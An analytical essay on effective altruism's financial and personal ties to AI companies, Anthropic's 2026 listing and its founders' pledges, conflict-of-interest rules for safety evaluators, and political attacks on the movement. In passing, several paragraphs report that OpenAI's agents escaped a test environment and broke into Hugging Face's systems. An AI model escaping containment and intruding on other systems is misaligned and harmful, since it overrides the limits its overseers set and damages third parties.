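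Many people blamed effective altruism for Altman's dismissal, and some of the circumstances looked bad. A month earlier, Toner had co-written a CSET paper that compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to hold back its own chatbot, and Altman had complained to her about it. After dismissing him, the board approached Dario Amodei about taking over as chief executive and merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and Amodei declined. Toner had once worked for Amodei's brother-in-law, Karnofsky.

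Toner and McCauley could not have removed Altman alone. Sutskever had collected much of the evidence against him, and Toner later said that Altman had repeatedly withheld information and that the board had therefore learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. A law firm hired by OpenAI to investigate concluded in March 2024 that trust had broken down and that worries about product safety had not caused the dismissal. OpenAI's role in the inquiry is a reason for caution, but the findings match Toner's account that honesty was the main issue.

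Effective altruism most clearly influenced who sat on the board. Two members joined through their ties to the movement, and they were prepared to dismiss a successful chief executive. Those ties may also have made them more alert to what he was not telling them.

Altman returned within five days, after nearly all of OpenAI's employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft. Toner and McCauley lost their seats. In 2017 Open Philanthropy had regarded a place on the board as the main benefit of its grant, but in 2023 a majority of the board could not uphold its most important decision against opposition from staff and investors.

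### What Anthropic's listing changes

Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 could turn its employees into the field's largest donors. The seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts their holdings at about 240 million shares each, so the promise covers roughly 1.34 billion shares. These were worth $112 billion at the offer price of $83, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026).

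Nolan reported on 28 November that the company's market value had fallen towards $1 trillion. Fortune reported in December that the shares had recovered to about 45 per cent above the offer price.

| Anthropic's share price | Approximate value of the founders' pledge |
|---|---|
| Offer price, $83 | $112 billion |
| First day's close, up 17 per cent | $131 billion |
| If the company is worth $1 trillion | $74 billion |
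| 4 December, up about 45 per cent | $162 billion |

A one-dollar change in the share price adds or removes about $1.3 billion, more than Coefficient Giving committed to AI in any year before 2026.

Anthropic has also promised 5 per cent of its shares to a fund of its own, subject to stockholders' approval. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may add another 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a baseline. If the baseline were $1.5 trillion, the fund would start with $75 billion in shares, and a rise in the company's value to $2.25 trillion could increase that to about $158 billion. The fund may make large donations to non-profits but will not use its Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving. Because the company will own the fund outright, a policy institute that accepted its money would be taking money from Anthropic.

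Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees will give too, and the company matches their gifts of shares. Most employees cannot sell or donate the bulk of their shares until spring 2027.

Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to what people intend to give. According to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, she expected the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create $370 billion in charitable assets. Her annual figure implies donors would give away about a tenth of that each year. Berger expects roughly $40 billion a year, which Stan reports is four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends.

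If donors put just 5% of $37 billion into AI safety, they would give $1.85 billion, the total that the 13 funders on Manifund's list expected to give in 2026. Nobody knows whether they will give that much. The Giving What We Can pledge is not legally binding. David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people often give little at first because they are busy, but he expected Anthropic's founders to keep their promises eventually.

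Much of the money may also go elsewhere. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures have committed $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 to 2028. They are spending faster partly because they expect much more money from Good Ventures and other donors, as Reid (2026) explains in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*. Expected wealth is therefore already affecting grants.

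Recipients of the coming donations are less likely to have to return the money than recipients of FTX funds were. Jeff Kaufman, who works in biosecurity and has written about the donations, told Transformer that gifts of honestly earned shares would not be clawed back even if the industry collapsed. A crash would still reduce future grants.

A fall in AI share prices could already hurt several funders at once, and it would now do more damage. Stan writes that independent scrutiny is "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". If a model caused a serious accident and Anthropic's shares lost half their value, governments would immediately want more research on safety rules, just as the donors who could pay for it became much poorer. An institute could protect itself by asking donors to sell their shares early and keeping a cash reserve.

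### Williams's case against the movement

On the day of the listing, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement had become too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI. The first claim is about the movement's interests and the second is about its beliefs, and either could be true without the other. Williams wants humanists to take over the lead.

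The shares, marriages and jobs described above support the charge about interests. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, makes the more specific accusation that Coefficient Giving refuses to fund her group, which campaigns to halt AI development, because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. Her evidence is mainly the refusal itself, and the funder turns down most applicants.

Anthropic responds that a careful company at the front of the field improves the others. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wanted to create "a race to the top on safety". If that works, an effective altruist who helps Anthropic is restraining the industry from inside. Other companies have adopted similar safety policies, which gives this view some support, but Moskovitz's own complaint about racing counts against it.

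The best test of funded groups' independence is what they do when their work conflicts with a company's interests. In 2024 the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy had funded, co-sponsored a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for weaker enforcement, then decided that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it.

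Support for chip export controls is much weaker evidence of independence. The controls cost NVIDIA sales, but Dario Amodei has argued for them too, so a group can support them without upsetting Anthropic.

The Center for AI Safety challenged Anthropic the day before the company's listing by leading *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories accuse Anthropic of using "safety branding" to attract investors while weakening its safety pledges and racing to build AI that improves itself. More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They include Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was an early recipient of Open Philanthropy's money, and Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Resolution.

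Irving's signature is the most significant because he co-founded Resolution, the organisation with the most to lose. Resolution's $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving is the funder's largest for AI safety, yet Irving was willing to condemn Anthropic, the company closest to that funder. He would hardly have done so if Coefficient Giving punished grantees for attacking Anthropic, unless he had badly misjudged it. But dropping such an eminent researcher would embarrass the funder, so a junior analyst may not feel equally free.

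The signatories are otherwise a very mixed group, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development. The statement shows that people with movement funding can oppose Anthropic, but also that much of the opposition comes from outside the movement, as Williams would like.

Other safety advocates have fought Anthropic over legislation. In October 2026, a federal bill drafted by the company leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the bill not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

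These cases refute the strongest form of Williams's first charge, that ties to the industry prevent the movement's grantees from opposing it. They don't show that the movement can stop the industry. The California bill failed, and Anthropic raised more than $81 billion despite the statement. A movement with no ties to the industry might have had no more success, given the sums at stake.

Williams's charge about beliefs is harder to assess. Dan Hendrycks, who leads the Center for AI Safety, made a similar charge in the same magazine, arguing that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it. Someone who counts everyone's wellbeing equally and thinks AIs can be happy could reach that conclusion. But most AI governance work by the movement's grantees has aimed instead to keep people in control, so the charge applies more to some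 individuals' philosophy than to the research.

### Conflict-of-interest rules

Funders have written rules for some of these ties. Coefficient Giving has promised to give away its shares, and Astralis refuses money from AI companies and their staff. Grantees' rules differ just as widely.

Among the groups that might receive Anthropic money, METR has one of the stricter policies. It told Transformer that it accepts nothing from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk, and that it is usually stricter in practice. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. As of March 2026, the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had not published policies on gifts from employees of the leading companies.

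The largest gap concerns donations from ordinary employees of AI companies. METR's written rule would let it take money from an Anthropic engineer who had no part in METR's work, even though that engineer's wealth might depend on METR's next report. This matters because Anthropic's scaling policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky has acknowledged that Anthropic employees could be a major source of donations for the non-profits best placed to review it.

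Money can also reach an institute indirectly. Anthropic works with companies that run donor-advised funds, which can make grants without naming the donor. An employee could instead give to one of Coefficient Giving's pooled funds, which might then support an evaluator that would have refused the money from the employee. To prevent this, an evaluator would have to ask each funder how much of its income comes from people with shares in AI companies, and set a limit on that amount.

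Rules about money also don't cover personal ties like those Open Philanthropy disclosed in 2017, when Karnofsky was living with two OpenAI researchers. A funder could require staff to withdraw from decisions about companies where their relatives or housemates work, and publish each withdrawal with the grant. Decisions about a company's critics are harder, because a grantmaker married to one of the company's executives has as much reason to withdraw from a decision about funding a critic such as PauseAI as from one about funding the company.

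## Effective altruism as an accusation in AI politics

In 2026, Trump administration officials and their allies treated ties to effective altruism as a reason to dismiss a researcher's work, rather than to read it more carefully, as is reasonable when a researcher has ties to an AI company. The accusation is easy to make because one funder supplies most of the philanthropic money for AI safety, and many people in the field have had a grant, job or conference invitation connected to that funder.

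An official who applied this test consistently would have to reject reassuring research as well as alarming research. For example, RAND had already received money from Open Philanthropy when it reported that chatbots did not measurably increase the risk of a biological attack.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", by which he meant a network of effective altruist billionaires with a $1 billion plot to turn the public against the technology. In a Fortune report, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Roytburg (2025) traced the $1 billion figure to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies tech culture and has mapped hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it. Weiss-Blatt attributed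 much of the groups' money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried, and described the movement as top-down.

The sum is plausible, since Open Philanthropy's AI grants alone came to roughly $850 million by the end of 2025. Sacks called the sum "propaganda money", but Weiss-Blatt was counting money for studying or reducing existential risk, much of which pays for technical research.

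His evidence that the propaganda had worked was a poll in which 83 per cent of respondents in China, but only 39 per cent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in their press, politics and recent economic history, so the gap can't show how donors affected American opinion. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worried about cheating, bias and lost jobs. If donors had manufactured the public's fears, those fears would probably match the donors' own. Adelstein also doubted that hundreds of groups with similar language were necessarily working together.

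Open Philanthropy replied that AI had enormous potential as well as unprecedented risks, and that it supported nonpartisan work on managing them.

### The campaign of September 2026

Sacks's phrase became part of a wider campaign after several weeks of bad news about AI. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying AI companies were gambling with people's lives. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet.

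The same month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on developers to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He noted that critics had already accused his company of hype, "doomerism" and seeking rules that would benefit it. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also called for a slower pace.

Trump answered on 14 September, in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, saying of the idea that AI would take over, "The whole thing is a hoax." Scribner reported that in the same week the Department of War posted its slogan about Americanism, and Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of its research, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. On 16 September an account linked to the department posted a picture of Trump with a raised fist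 and the caption "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country", according to *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026). Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has accused effective altruists of trying to "strong arm the United States military into submission". *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described officials as casting effective altruists as the enemy.

A memo then began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and reported in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work for the White House. The adviser wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". The memo named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the network, and called their family and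 professional ties "The Anthropic knot". It also brought up abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, without directly connecting any of them to Amodei.

Amodei was an early supporter of effective altruism, but Ord and MacAskill founded the movement at Oxford. Altman, Hassabis and Musk had also called for a slower pace, but Trump's allies mainly targeted Amodei, whose company had quarrelled with the administration all year. Sources told Curi and Caputo that they saw him as an easy foil because of his politics as well as his focus on safety.

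The administration also had an argument that didn't depend on anyone's ties to effective altruism or on effective altruists' views about unrelated subjects such as shrimp welfare. Officials feared that slowing down would let China overtake the United States. People can debate this by comparing the two countries' models and chips and considering whether China would keep to an agreement.

Conservative writers also invoked Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's most notorious donor. Strom (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*, was partly right about the money, since FTX was an early investor in Anthropic. But FTX no longer holds the shares, and Bankman-Fried's fraud is not evidence about whether people can control advanced AI.

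### Critics on the left

Writers on the left were attacking effective altruism at the same time, for nearly the opposite reason. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), published in The New Republic, argued that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. Bunk's earlier essay, *Elite Universities Gave Us Effective Altruism, the Dumbest Idea of the Century*, calls it "at heart a conservative movement" and says it presents billionaires as a solution to global poverty when they are its cause. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles political donors, meanwhile describes Coefficient Giving as "left-of-center".

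Both sets of critics distrust a small group of very rich people who use a moral theory to decide what is good for everyone else, and both call the movement a cult. The New York Post called it a "wacky cult". Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, called it a dangerous cult and described Anthropic as "basically an EA organization". Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism* objects that effective altruists regard a parent's preference for their own child over a distant stranger as an evolutionary defect. The memo's line about shrimp and families is a cruder version of that complaint.

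Sacks thinks effective altruist donors obstruct the AI industry, while Gyauch-Lewis thinks the donors' philosophy serves the industry's owners. Both can cite examples, because the same funders have backed groups that fought for strict laws and have themselves owned shares in Anthropic.

Similar complaints have come from some people who fear AI more than the administration does. On 9 September, before the campaign began, *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, 2026) accused utilitarians at AI companies of caring too much about machines' happiness. The memo likewise accused effective altruists of preferring "possible machine minds" to Americans. But Hendrycks and Williams want to restrain AI companies, whereas the administration wants AI to advance faster.

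Critics can challenge the movement's priorities without pointing to anyone's personal connections. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) argues that extreme optimism and extreme pessimism about AI both weaken efforts to govern it. A safety researcher can answer that argument with evidence about what current and future systems might do, but has no comparable answer to the charge of having once worked for the wrong organisation.

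### The Stanford Review's investigation

The most detailed attempt to prove a plot appeared in a Stanford student publication. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) alleged a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. He argued that a network of effective altruists had exploited the Hugging Face break-in, Coxon's resignation and an open letter from AI company employees.

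The letter appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. Two non-profits, Guidelight and Encode, helped organise it. Wang linked both groups to effective altruism.

| Link | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Page Hedley of Guidelight has had an account on the movement's forum since 2015 and spoke at EA Global in 2016 | Acquaintance |
| Hedley worked in 2024 and 2025 at Longview, which received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund | A past employer; the Future Fund had collapsed in 2022 |
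| Hedley advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving | A donor to another organisation he works with |
| Steven Adler of Guidelight used to work at the Roots of Progress Institute, whose founder Wang calls an effective altruist | A past employer |
| Adler gave to a political committee that gets most of its money from a group Anthropic funds | A political preference he shares with Anthropic |
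| The Survival and Flourishing Fund supports Encode | Direct funding of one of the letter's organisers |

Only the last link shows a donor close to the movement paying an organiser of the letter, so it is fair to ask what the grant was for. For Guidelight, Wang relies on its leaders' careers and on a donation that Adler made rather than received.

Such links are also easy to find by chance. Suppose a reporter checks for five kinds of tie to the movement, such as a forum account or a past employer, and each kind is held by a fifth of people in AI policy, independently of the others. The reporter will find at least one tie in 67 per cent of people. If two people run an organisation, there is a 45 per cent chance that both will have one. To show that Guidelight's leaders are unusual, Wang would have to compare them with other people who do similar work.

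Wang also pointed to Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, two congressmen who introduced AI bills on 23 July. Anthropic ranked second among Lieu's campaign contributors for 2025–26 and first among Obernolte's. American companies can't give directly to federal candidates, so these totals come from employees and company political committees. The contributions may well have bought goodwill, but Lieu explained his timing more simply, saying that an OpenAI model had just "hacked its way into Hugging Face".

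Wang also wrote, inaccurately, that the letter called on the government to slow AI development. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI. They wanted governments and companies to have the option of slowing down, but did not ask them to do so. The signatories include people outside the movement, such as Ilya Sutskever.

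Some coordination certainly took place, since somebody has to organise any letter with more than a thousand signatures. The statement doesn't mention the break-in, so its organisers may have started work before OpenAI disclosed it, but preparing a letter is ordinary advocacy. Wang's larger charge would need evidence of a common plan, such as messages in which donors, Guidelight and Coxon agreed on timing, a grant that required the letter, or testimony from a participant. It would also help to show that the supposed participants did something they would not have done independently.

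The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made a similar allegation about the resignation in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He argued that Coxon had worried about AI long before he joined OpenAI and Anthropic, and that an effective altruist network helped him choose the timing. Even so, Goertzel thought Coxon's fear seemed sincere. Coxon also left two months before he would have received his shares, which is some evidence that the resignation was not a publicity stunt.

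*One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026) explains the reaction without assuming that anyone planned it. Researchers had resigned over safety before and received little attention outside their own community. By September, the break-in and AI's rapid progress had made many more people ready to listen, and Coxon "stumbled into this new powder keg". Both accounts fit the scale of the reaction, but Lambert's explains why earlier resignations by people with the same beliefs and contacts had not caused a similar one.

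### Election money on both sides

Campaign spending is better evidence of political intent than a conference talk, because donors give money to influence who makes the law. Anthropic is the main funder of Public First, a non-profit that supplies most of the money for Jobs and Democracy PAC, the committee Adler gave to. Critics can fairly say that Anthropic is trying to shape the rules it will have to follow. But this is a company's political spending, and calling it effective altruist money obscures whose commercial interests are involved.

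Industry-backed committees such as Leading the Future oppose safety advocates. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, were labelling safety advocates "doomers" and accusing them of impeding American progress and promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. These super PACs had backing from Meta, OpenAI and tech figures allied with Trump. Meta and OpenAI have their own interest in the matter, since they would have to obey the same regulation. By September the label had become awkward for OpenAI because its own chief executive was asking for a slower pace.

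### Disavowals, openness and a new name

Anthropic's leaders have mostly responded by rejecting the label. Curi and Caputo quote Daniela Amodei as saying in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, who helps write the principles that guide Claude, has said effective altruism is "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has told interviewers he is not a member.

These statements may fail to persuade anyone even if they are sincere. The movement has no membership to resign from, and Amodei signed its best-known giving pledge. Critics can also point out that many people stopped using the name after FTX collapsed but kept the ideas. If an opponent treats every denial as concealment, someone who has left the movement cannot prove it.

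Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), saw the attention as a chance to open up. He told AFP, in a report carried by eNCA, that the movement's ideas were "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes". This openness was a change from the years after 2015, when journalists could no longer treat the conferences as on the record. AFP also quoted an attendee at the New York conference in October 2026 who rejected the idea that effective altruists all think alike. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who leads Giving What We Can, said the movement's lack of a leader was a good thing, though it meant that "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

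Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, about a week after Fortune reported Sacks's attack, but it had decided to change its name before the attack. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) dates the leadership's debate about the name to February of that year. The organisation then hired a naming agency and spent about six months on the change.

The funder gave several reasons for changing its name. It was working with more donors, but outsiders still regarded it as another name for Good Ventures. People also confused it with better-known organisations. "Open" had referred partly to its unusual transparency, including notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, which the funder had found impractical as it grew. In the new name, "co" stands for collaboration and "efficient" for cost-effectiveness, while a coefficient multiplies whatever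 it is paired with.

None of these stated reasons is political, though an organisation trying to escape a damaging association would be unlikely to say so. The amount that Coefficient Giving directed from other donors more than doubled between 2024 and November 2025, which supports the official account. It also kept the same three criteria for choosing causes. Each fund now has its own list of featured grants in place of a single central database, which may make scrutiny harder. The new name has not ended the old association. By April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer was describing Coefficient Giving as Moskovitz's philanthropy in an article about "doomers".

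The label may also become less accurate. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, a post on the movement's forum, describes AI safety as a separate field with its own institutions, and says AI safety student groups are often displacing effective altruist ones. Someone who enters the field through one of these groups may have no connection to effective altruism other than a grant.

### Public opinion and access to government

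Public concern about AI persisted despite the attacks. Nolan and Forlini cite a Politico poll, published shortly after the campaign began, in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. They write that anti-AI sentiment seems to have grown since the attacks started.

A single poll can't establish that, because it includes no earlier results for the same question. Even a rise in concern would not prove that the campaign had backfired, since Americans were also hearing about Coxon, the break-in and the AI executives' own warnings. Perhaps concern would have been higher still without the attacks. The result does weaken Adelstein's defence from the previous year, because the public now appeared to share the donors' main fear as well as worrying about jobs.

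Researchers could measure the label's effect directly with an experiment. They could show everyone the same proposal for testing AI models, tell a random half that effective altruists had paid for the research behind it, and compare support among Republicans and Democrats. This would also show whether the accusation matters to people who had never heard of the movement.

Nolan and Forlini report a fear that the attacks could destroy the emerging bipartisan agreement on AI rules. Little public evidence so far shows whether researchers have lost access to officials. The clearest known refusal concerns Amodei, who runs a company. When Anthropic staff asked about a meeting with Trump, White House officials advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird" for the president, one of the officials told Curi and Caputo. That happened months before the memo, so the memo cannot have caused it.

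It would be hard to detect whether less famous people were being excluded, because an aide who decides not to return a researcher's call leaves no record. One measure could be the number of Republican offices willing to host the Horizon fellowship's 2027 cohort. A sharp fall would suggest that the accusation had led some offices to exclude people.
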